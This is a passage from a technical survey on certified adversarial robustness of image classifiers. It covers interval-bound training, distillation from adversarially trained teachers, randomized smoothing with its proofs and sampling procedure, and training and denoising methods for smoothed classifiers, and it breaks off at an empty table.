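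The attack still matters, since both SABR and CC-IBP certify far fewer images at 2/255 without one. Training needs inputs that come close to fooling the network, but the loss at those inputs need not match the worst-case loss. Another part of the original argument still holds, which is that a small box puts less pressure on the network to shrink its output intervals. CC-IBP reduces the same pressure by multiplying the interval bound by α, which is only 0.01 at 2/255.

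It is less clear whether a loss has to be expressive. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* later reported that a retuned IBP-R averaged 41.10% natural and 25.95% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, close to CC-IBP's 41.31% and 26.45%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R's certified accuracy was 2.7 points lower than CC-IBP's, and at 8/255 IBP-R has never been competitive. Expressiveness therefore seems most valuable when a method has to work at both small and large radii.

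### Matching a teacher's features

Adversarially trained networks have much higher natural accuracy than certifiable ones. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy by knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is a PGD-trained network whose weights stay fixed. The student trains on a loss that mixes an attack with a bound, as before, and only the student needs to be certified.

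Alessandro De Palma's CC-Dist, the method introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a feature-matching term to CC-IBP. The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, 512 numbers in the CIFAR-10 network. Ideally the student's features would stay close to the teacher's for every allowed image, so the quantity to limit is

max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖(student's features at x′) − (teacher's features at x)‖²

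where the norm on the outside is Euclidean. This maximum is as difficult to compute as the worst-case loss, and CC-Dist approximates it in the same way. For each feature it takes the student's value at the attack and the student's interval bounds over the allowed region, and forms a narrower interval with ends

(1 − α) · (value at the attack) + α · (lower bound)

(1 − α) · (value at the attack) + α · (upper bound)

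The penalty for that feature is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the narrower interval. Suppose the student's feature is 0.6 at the attack, its bounds are 0.2 and 1.4, and the teacher's value is 0.5. With α = 0.25, the narrower interval runs from 0.5 to 0.8, so the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. The penalty would be 0.01 at α = 0 and 0.81 at α = 1. CC-Dist averages the penalties over all features, multiplies the average by 5, and adds the result to the CC-IBP loss.

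When both terms use the same α, passing the narrower feature intervals through the linear last layer gives exactly the mixed margins of CC-IBP. In the two-neuron network, the hidden neurons have the values 2 and 0 at the attack (1, 1), and their full intervals are both [0, 2]. With α = 0.25, the narrower intervals are [1.5, 2] and [0, 0.5]. The margin over these intervals is at least 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same value that CC-IBP uses.

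De Palma compared CC-Dist with CC-IBP using the same code, training six networks with each method for every test. The table lists average natural accuracy, then average certified accuracy.

| Test | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
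| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

All the gains are larger than the variation between runs, except for certified accuracy at 8/255. These are the fairest figures for the effect of the teacher, because CC-IBP itself does better here on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 than in the 2023 paper, thanks to smaller values of α. Adding similar terms to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised natural accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points at the smaller radii. At 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP showed no clear gain. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at that radius.

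Only part of the teacher's accuracy transfers to the student. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher classified 88.23% of unperturbed images correctly, nearly seven points more than one of its students. But a verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the teacher, compared with 64.4% for that student.

A teacher with ordinary training does not work as well. At 2/255, its student had almost the same natural accuracy, 81.48%, but only 62.52% certified accuracy, lower than CC-IBP without a teacher. A more accurate teacher also doesn't always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, a larger teacher with 50.90% natural accuracy gave a worse student than the usual teacher with 47.18%, though De Palma had trained the larger teacher for fewer epochs.

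Distillation adds little to the training time on CIFAR-10, where the teacher takes about 37 minutes and the student four and a half hours. On TinyImageNet the teacher needs longer training, and the total rises by almost 70%. CC-Dist networks also take longer to verify, an estimated 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, compared with 20 for CC-IBP.

### Matching a teacher's probabilities

Matteo Melis and colleagues use the teacher in a different way in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a comparison of output probabilities:

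loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher's probabilities at x, student's probabilities at the attack) + α · (bound loss)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) is the sum over classes of p_i · ln(p_i/q_i). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal, and positive otherwise, so minimizing it trains the student to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. The bound loss still uses the true label and doesn't use the teacher.

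For a fixed attack, this comparison has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes the margin up. In a two-class problem, a teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 90% sets a target margin of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, and the loss rises again beyond it. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with intervals.

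In the two-neuron network, the student's margin of 1 at the attack corresponds to a probability of 73%. With the 90% teacher, the divergence is 0.088, and AD-CERT's loss at α = 0.25 is

0.75 · 0.088 + 0.25 · 1.313 = 0.394

This is lower than MTL-IBP's 0.563 because the student is already fairly close to its target. AD-CERT equals the bound loss at α = 1, but it is not an expressive loss because at α = 0 it equals the divergence, which is neither the attack loss nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

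On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 79.21% natural and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, it reached 40.06% and 28.19%. Melis and colleagues compare these results with the published figures for a single set of CC-Dist networks. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points higher in all three tests, but its natural accuracy was 1.4 to 3.7 points lower.

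The results in both papers generally favor giving the teacher the clean image rather than the attacked one. Using the attacked image lowered AD-CERT's natural and certified accuracy at 8/255. It also lowered both for CC-Dist at 2/255, but at 8/255 CC-Dist gained half a point of natural accuracy and lost half a point of certified accuracy.

The two methods can train the student on different kinds of images because their losses differ. Melis and colleagues trained a student only to match the teacher's probabilities on clean images, with no attack or bound in the loss. It withstood attacks on 30.72% of test images at 2/255, compared with 73.62% for a student trained to match them on attacked images. CC-Dist already includes the attack in its CC-IBP term, and De Palma found that matching features on clean images in CC-Dist worked about as well as the full method, with 81.52% natural and 64.50%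 certified accuracy.

### Conflicting comparisons of the two methods

Melis and colleagues also ran CC-Dist themselves. They trained both methods in the CTBENCH library with the same teacher, training procedure and verifier, and with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist did far worse than in De Palma's experiments (natural accuracy first, then certified):

| Test | CC-Dist, De Palma's average | CC-Dist, rerun | AD-CERT, same comparison |
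|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% / 64.43% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 79.21% / 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% / 35.05% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 53.49% / 35.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% / 27.61% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 41.38% / 27.68% |

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that matching probabilities gives up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than matching features, based on rerun figures for CC-Dist. With De Palma's own figures for CC-Dist, the largest difference is under one point.

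Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. They note that α and the penalty on large weights were the same as in De Palma's experiments, which leaves the teacher as the main difference. But they tested other teachers only at 8/255, where CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81%. These results provide little evidence about whether another teacher would reduce the shortfall of more than four points at 2/255.

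The CTBENCH training procedure also differs in averaging the network's weights during training and in how it handles batch normalisation. On TinyImageNet, it multiplies the robust part of the loss by 0.7 and adds a separate loss on clean images, which the original CC-Dist loss doesn't contain. The same α can therefore give a different balance between accuracy and ease of certification.

The adversarial accuracies suggest that this is what happened. At 2/255, the rerun CC-Dist network withstood a strong set of attacks on 69.97% of test images, almost the same as the 70.62% that De Palma measured. But the verifier could prove robustness for ten points fewer, compared with six points fewer in De Palma's experiments. The pattern was the same on TinyImageNet. The rerun networks were about as hard to attack as the originals but harder to certify, and the usual remedy is a larger α.

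De Palma's comparison of matching features with matching probabilities gave the opposite ranking. At 2/255, matching probabilities reached 80.61% natural and 63.65% certified accuracy, against 81.55% and 64.60% for the CC-Dist network with the same teacher. However, the probability-matching version was not AD-CERT, because it added the divergence to the full CC-IBP loss and compared the teacher with the mixed leads. It also used a teacher that De Palma had selected for CC-Dist. In each paper, then, the proposed method did better under settings chosen for it. Separating the effect of the loss from the effect of the settings would require tuning α and the teacher for both methods within one training procedure.

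## Randomized smoothing and its certified radius

Box-based methods pass bounds through the network layer by layer, so they need its weights. Most of their difficulties arise because the bounds loosen as they pass through the layers. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs to build a second classifier, and certifies that classifier instead. The second classifier's predictions can't change abruptly, however the network behaves.

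### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier f can be any function that takes an image and returns a class. The smoothed classifier g is defined by

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

The noise adds an independent Gaussian draw to each pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This noise level σ is the same for all images. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class at x, and pB the probability of the runner-up. These probabilities are exact, so g is not random.

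The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet image at the usual input size has 150,528 pixel values, and at σ = 0.5 the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, while the certified perturbations have a length of about 1. Smoothing works because the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of a slightly altered image x′ have almost the same distribution. The base classifier therefore predicts each class with nearly the same frequency in both cases, and a certificate has to bound the difference.

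### From differential privacy to the exact radius

Several researchers had used random noise as a defence without proving anything about it. The first proof came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy limits how much a single record in a database can influence the published result of a computation. A randomized computation is (β, γ)-private if, for any two databases that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

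P(result from the first is in S) ≤ e^β · P(result from the second is in S) + γ

Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and required the inequality for any two images within a distance L of each other. A standard theorem states that Gaussian noise achieves this, for β up to 1, if

σ = (L/β) · √(2 ln(1.25/γ))

Let pA′ and pB′ be the probabilities of the same two classes at the altered image. Using the inequality once in each direction gives

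pA′ ≥ (pA − γ)/e^β and pB′ ≤ e^β · pB + γ

The leading class therefore stays ahead whenever pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β)γ.

Their system, PixelDP, averages the network's scores under noise instead of counting votes. For ImageNet, they placed a small noisy network in front of Inception, a large pretrained image classifier, and fine-tuned Inception to work with it. The combined network, the first of its size to be certified, had 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 but lost 8.5 points of natural accuracy.

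Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It has an adjustable order α, which is unrelated to the mixing coefficient of expressive losses. For two Gaussians with the same σ and centres a distance d apart, the divergence is αd²/(2σ²), and running a classifier on the noisy images can't increase it. Li and colleagues proved that the most likely class can change only if the divergence is at least

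−ln(1 − pA − pB + 2 · [½(pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α)))

Any d that keeps αd²/(2σ²) below this value is safe. Each α above 1 gives a valid radius, and they take the largest.

Both proofs replace the two Gaussians with a summary of how much they differ, which discards information. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, compared the Gaussians directly. They proved that g returns the same class everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

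R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because such a variable is below 1.28 nine times out of ten. With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA, and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The table gives the radius from each proof at σ = 0.5, with pB = 1 − pA.

| pA | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
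|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

Because β can't exceed 1, the first bound limits the radius to 0.57σ even when the base classifier is almost unanimous. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives the exact radius from a newer and finer definition of differential privacy, so the limit is not inherent to using differential privacy.

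### Proof for two classes

Suppose the base classifier f returns class A with probability pA, above one half, on noisy copies of x, and an attacker shifts x by a vector δ of length d. The smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A with probability above one half on noisy copies of x + δ. We know only pA about f, so we need the lowest value this second probability can take for any f with the given pA.

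A base classifier is, for this purpose, a choice of region: the set of images it labels A. The region must have probability pA under the noise around x, and the worst one has as little probability as possible under the noise around x + δ. At any image z, the ratio of the second density to the first is

exp(t·d/σ² − d²/(2σ²))

where t is how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio depends only on t and rises with it. The worst region therefore consists of the images with the smallest t, taken in order until their probability around x reaches pA. This is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same probability around x leaves out part of the half-space and makes up for it with images beyond the plane. Each of those has a higher ratio, so the exchange raises the probability around x + δ. This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson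 lemma, a theorem from 1933 about the best way to decide which of two distributions a sample came from.

It remains to find the plane and compute the probability after the shift. Around x, the value of t is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The half-space t ≤ k has probability Φ(k/σ), and setting this equal to pA gives k = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Around x + δ, the mean of t is d instead of 0, so the same half-space has probability

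Φ((k − d)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

Φ exceeds one half exactly when its argument is positive, so class A keeps its majority as long as

d < σΦ⁻¹(pA)

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the plane lies 0.64 from x. A shift of 0.3 lowers the worst-case probability from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

With more than two classes, the worst case has a second half-space, on the far side, for the runner-up. The runner-up's probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ), and the two classes' probabilities are equal when d reaches the R given by the general formula. That formula can certify a class without a majority. For example, at σ = 0.5, a top class with 40% of the probability and a runner-up with 20% give a radius of 0.15.

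Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a second proof, based on how steeply the class probabilities can change. They show that Φ⁻¹ of any class's probability under noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A shift of length d therefore lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most d/σ, so the two can't meet before d reaches R. The half-space is again the extreme case because it produces the steepest change. Applying Φ⁻¹ first is essential because a similar limit on the probabilities themselves, which they also derive, never certifies a radius above 0.63σ.

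The proof by divergences is still useful where the half-space argument becomes too complicated. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) consider an attacker who can also corrupt the training data. Their noise includes a random choice of training examples, which makes the density ratio very hard to work with, so they bound divergences for each source of randomness and combine the bounds.

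### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because, for every shift longer than R, a base classifier built from half-spaces has the same pA and pB but its smoothed version changes its prediction under that shift. No proof that uses only these two probabilities can therefore certify a larger radius, or any larger region that contains the ball.

The smoothed version of a particular network may still be robust beyond its certified radius. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged, and R equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, the distance to the smoothed classifier's decision boundary can exceed R by any amount.

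Cohen and colleagues show this with a classifier whose input is a single number. It returns class B between −t and t and class A everywhere else. With σ = 1 and t = 0.66, adding noise to the input 0 gives a value between −t and t 49% of the time, so pA is 0.51 and the certified radius is only 0.025. Moving the input away from 0 in either direction makes values in that interval less likely, so the smoothed classifier returns A for every input and its true radius is infinite. The formula gives only 0.025 because it must also hold for a half-space with the same pA, whose true radius is 0.025. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about the base classifier.

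### Certifying by sampling

Cohen and colleagues estimate the probability by sampling. For each image, their procedure is as follows.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on the class's true probability from this count. The chance that the bound is too high must be at most η, the failure probability.
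4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The two samples have to be separate. A class may be the most frequent in a sample partly by chance, so estimating its probability from that same sample would tend to overstate it. If step 1 picks a class that is not the most likely one, the procedure abstains with probability at least 1 − η. The true probability of such a class is at most one half, so the bound exceeds one half with probability at most η.

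Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of pA at which a count at least this high would occur with probability η. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that this bound is slightly more cautious than necessary. With η = 0.001, a class that wins 90,000 of the 100,000 votes gets a bound of 0.897, so at σ = 0.5 its radius is 0.63 instead of the 0.64 that pA = 0.9 would give. A class needs roughly 50,500 votes to avoid abstention.

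If all 100,000 votes agree, the bound is the solution of p^100,000 = 0.001, which is about 0.99993. The radius is then 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5, which is the maximum for any image. This maximum applies even to a base classifier that returns the same class for every image. Ten times as many samples would raise it only to about 4.3σ.

The procedure assigns the runner-up all the probability outside the leading class instead of estimating the runner-up's share separately. Cohen and colleagues found this assumption to be close to the truth for most images. When that probability is spread over several classes, the simplified formula can give a much smaller radius than the general one. With pA = 0.6, pB = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the general formula gives a radius of 0.27 and the simplified one 0.13.

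Predicting a class without a radius takes far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues use a second procedure that compares the votes for the top two classes and abstains if the difference could be due to chance. With 100 votes, η = 0.001 and only two classes in contention, it abstains unless the top class gets at least 67 votes. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and the same η, 100 votes gave 65% correct predictions and 12% abstentions, while 10,000 votes gave 69% and 1%.

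An attacker may be able to force an abstention even within the certified radius. For example, an image with pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 0.64. In the worst case, a shift of 0.6 lowers the correct class's probability to 53%. The smoothed classifier's prediction is still correct, as the theorem guarantees, but a vote over 100 noisy samples will nearly always end in abstention because the margin is too small. Cohen and colleagues point out that one could instead certify a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a comfortable lead.

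### Choosing the noise level

For a given pA, the certified radius is proportional to σ. However, more noise hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and pA falls. At σ = 0.5, a pA of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16. Doubling σ to 1 gives a larger radius only if pA stays above 0.88.

Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. For each noise level, they trained a separate base classifier on images with that amount of noise. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one that wasn't trained on noisy images usually gets small radii or none, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also notes. The table shows certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius. The value at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's natural accuracy.

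| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

With an ℓ2 budget of 1, an attacker can change 100 pixel values by 25/255 each, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each.

The zeros appear because sampling limits the certified radius to 3.8σ, which is 0.95 in the first row and 1.9 in the second. At every radius in the table, certified accuracy is highest at the lowest noise level that can certify that radius. Protecting against larger perturbations lowers natural accuracy, by 23 points between the first row and the last.

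These figures come from 500 test images, so each has a margin of error of about four points. False certificates have a smaller effect, since a correction that Cohen and colleagues derive for them lowers the 49% figure by only about one point.

On CIFAR-10, where they used a 110-layer network and certified the whole test set, the pattern was similar.

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
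| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Here the lowest usable noise level is not always the best. At radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 perform about equally well, and at radius 0.25 the lowest level performs slightly worse than the next. An image needs nearly unanimous votes to get a radius close to the ceiling, and slightly more noise lowers the share of votes needed for the same radius.

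Also in 2019, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% by training the base classifier differently, while keeping the same network design and certification procedure.

### How the certificate differs from a box-based one

Smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it applies to any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. The base classifier can have any architecture and size, and could even be a commercial service that returns only a class label.

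Smoothing can also do better than training on bounds when both use the same network. Cohen and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with a method of Eric Wong and others that trains on a linear relaxation. With the same small residual network, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest ℓ2 radii, and it was ahead at every radius with a 110-layer network. Cohen and colleagues attribute the small-network result to the restrictions that training on bounds imposes, which had driven many of the weights in Wong's network to zero. IBP does something similar when it switches neurons off. The comparison somewhat favoured smoothing, since Wong and colleagues had developed their method mainly for the ℓ∞ norm.

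The two-neuron network from the earlier sections, with margin 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows what smoothing gains by ignoring the layers. The nearest input it misclassifies lies 1.5 from the origin, but interval bounds prove robustness only for ε below 0.75. When the network is used as a base classifier at the origin with σ = 0.5, it is wrong if x₁ exceeds 1.5, which is three standard deviations away, and in two more distant regions that the noise almost never reaches. The probability of an error is 0.00136, so pA is 0.99864 and the certified radius is 1.499. This radius is close to 1.5 because the decision boundary near the origin is almost exactly the plane that the proof assumes as the worst case. With pA estimated from 100,000 samples, the radius would typically be about 1.46.

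The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. The base classifier can have an adversarial example very close to x, because a small misclassified region hardly affects the vote. Running the base network once on the original image therefore gives no guarantee, and getting one requires many runs for every prediction. A box-based certificate applies to the network itself, which needs only one run per prediction after verification.

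A box-based verifier checks one radius chosen in advance, while smoothing returns a radius for each image. These per-image radii give the certified accuracy at any radius up to the ceiling.

A certificate from smoothing, unlike a box-based one, holds only with probability 1 − η, but η can be made much smaller with little loss of radius. With 100,000 samples, lowering η from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

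## Training the classifier that is smoothed

Smoothing needs a base classifier that recognises images under noise. An ordinary network rarely does, because its training doesn't prepare it for so much noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 14. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports results with and without noise in training, for other noise distributions and for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values). At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, networks trained on noisy images had 56% to 70% certified accuracy, while those trained on clean images had 10% to 13%, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give.

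### Noisy copies as the baseline

The usual remedy is Gaussian augmentation, which Cohen and colleagues used. Each time a training image x comes up, the program adds fresh noise δ and minimises

average over δ of L(F(x + δ), y)

where F(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and L is cross-entropy. This costs about as much as ordinary training. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, treat the noise levels for training and for certification as separate settings, and expect the best results when the two are close.

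Gaussian augmentation works because the loss of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the average loss over the noisy copies, so reducing the average loss lowers an upper bound on it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use this argument for a related method in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. But the two quantities can be far apart. If the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another, the average loss is 1.20, while the loss of the average probability, 0.5, is only 0.69. Gaussian augmentation therefore puts a lot of weight on reducing the loss of the worst copies, although the smoothed classifier can still be correct when some copies are misclassified.

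### Training for the vote

SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. The share of votes changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so SmoothAdv replaces it with the average probability of the correct class. It looks for the point x′ within a chosen ℓ2 distance of x that maximises

−ln(average over δ of F_y(x′ + δ))

In practice the average is taken over m noisy copies. PGD follows the gradient of this sampled loss for T steps, and the network then trains on noisy copies of x′. Each image takes m(T + 1) forward and backward passes. With eight copies and ten attack steps that is 88 passes, compared with one for Gaussian augmentation.

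MACER, which Runtian Zhai and others introduced in 2020, needs no attack. It puts the average probabilities into the radius formula and adds the result to the objective:

loss = −ln(p_y) − λ · (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_y is the average probability of the correct class, p_B is the highest average probability of any other class, and λ is the weight of the radius term. The radius term applies only to images that the averaged classifier gets right, and it stops growing beyond a cap. MACER avoids the computation that the attack requires, but it needs many noisy copies of each image for stable training.

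Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, object to both methods' use of average probabilities because the certificate depends on the number of votes for each class, not on the confidence of each vote. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, and another gives it 0.99 on 80% of the copies and 0.01 on the rest. In a two-class problem, the first network classifies every copy correctly and gets the largest radius that sampling allows, while the second gets a radius of 0.42 at σ = 0.5. Yet the second network has the higher average probability, 0.79 compared with 0.60. Sharpening the probabilities before averaging reduces this mismatch.

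Their alternative is to penalise disagreement between noisy copies. If the network gives the same output on every copy, the smoothed classifier's radius is as large as it can be. With m copies, the loss is

(1/m) · sum over copies of [L(F(x + δᵢ), y) + λ · L(F(x + δᵢ), F̄)]

where F̄ is the mean of the m outputs and serves as the target in the second term. That term equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mean and each copy, plus the entropy of the mean, so it rewards agreement and also decisiveness. Two copies are enough, and there is no attack. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Jeong and Shin trained was more robust than those from the other methods they tested, and it trained 2.7 times as fast. Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.785 to 0.799.

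### Treating hard images differently

Heavy noise makes some images unrecognisable, and forcing a network to be robust on them lowers its accuracy on other images. CAT-RS, which Jongheon Jeong and others introduced in 2023, therefore adjusts the robustness required on each image according to the network's current accuracy p on noisy copies of it. The method makes M copies and draws a number K from a binomial distribution, as if counting the heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The network trains only on the K copies with the lowest loss. If K equals M, it also trains against an attack that searches for the worst noise near the copies. With four copies, this extra step applies 66% of the time to an image with p = 0.9, but only 6% of the time to one with p = 0.5.

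SmoothMix (2021), from the same group, deals with overconfidence instead. It attacks the smoothed classifier, mixes the attacked image with the original and trains the network to be less certain as the mixture approaches the attacked image.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) and *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) collected the published results. Each table entry is the certified accuracy at a given ℓ2 radius for the best of the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

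| Training | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv | 67.4% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 56% | 45% | 28% |
| MACER | 71.0% | 59.0% | 38.0% | 57% | 43% | 25% |
| Consistency | 68.8% | 58.1% | 37.8% | 50% | 44% | 24% |
| SmoothMix | 67.9% | 57.9% | 37.2% | 50% | 43% | 26% |
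| CAT-RS | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 38% | 35% | 27% |

These methods use the same networks, a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and no extra data. Their gain over Gaussian augmentation, about 15 points on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.5 and 1, therefore comes from the training objective. The choice of objective matters much less, since the five methods are within four points of each other on CIFAR-10 and the published figures for SmoothAdv alone vary by more than that. Jang and colleagues report 73% for SmoothAdv at radius 0.25.

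CAT-RS looks poor on ImageNet, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the low confidence of networks trained from scratch on such varied images. The comparison is probably unfair, because CAT-RS has a natural accuracy of 44% at every radius, which suggests that all its figures come from one network at σ = 1. At that noise level, Gaussian augmentation also had 44% natural accuracy, with 38% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and CAT-RS beat it by eight points at radius 2.

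Extra data helps more at small radii than at large ones. Allowing additional images in SmoothAdv training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.5 points at radius 0.25 but by only 1.3 points at radius 1.

### Removing the noise first

Training a large classifier from scratch on noisy images is expensive, and the result is of little use for anything else. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Hadi Salman and others left the classifier alone and put a denoiser in front of it:

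f(x + δ) = classifier(denoise(x + δ))

"Denoised Smoothing: A Provable Defense for Pretrained Classifiers" trains a denoiser and places it in front of the classifier. The certificate needs no change, because the denoiser and the classifier together are just another base classifier. Training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's prediction on the clean image worked better than training it to match pixel values. Adding the denoiser improved on using the classifier alone, even without access to the classifier's weights. On ImageNet, however, the method's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 33%, compared with 49% for Gaussian augmentation.

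Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. In training, a diffusion model sees images in the form

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from nearly 1 at the first time step to nearly 0 at the last. Smoothing produces x + σ · noise instead. Multiplying this by √a makes the two match if aσ² = 1 − a, so the right time step is the one where

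a = 1/(1 + σ²)

Diffusion models expect pixel values between −1 and 1, which is twice as wide as the usual range, so σ has to be doubled before calculating a. The standard noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 correspond to a = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues run it for only one step and use its estimate of the clean image x. This is much faster, and classifiers were also more accurate on these images than on those from the full process. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first estimate already contains all the available information about x, and that later steps add new noise and detail that was not in x.

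A 552-million-parameter diffusion model and BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter classifier, together certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 54.3% at radius 1 and 29.5% at radius 2. Neither model needed further training. The previous record at radius 0.5 was 57%. On CIFAR-10, the same method certified 76.7% of images at radius 0.25 and 32.1% at radius 1. The specially trained networks in the table above certified more images at radius 1.

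To test how much of this is due to the denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the 110-layer ResNet that the older methods use.

| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
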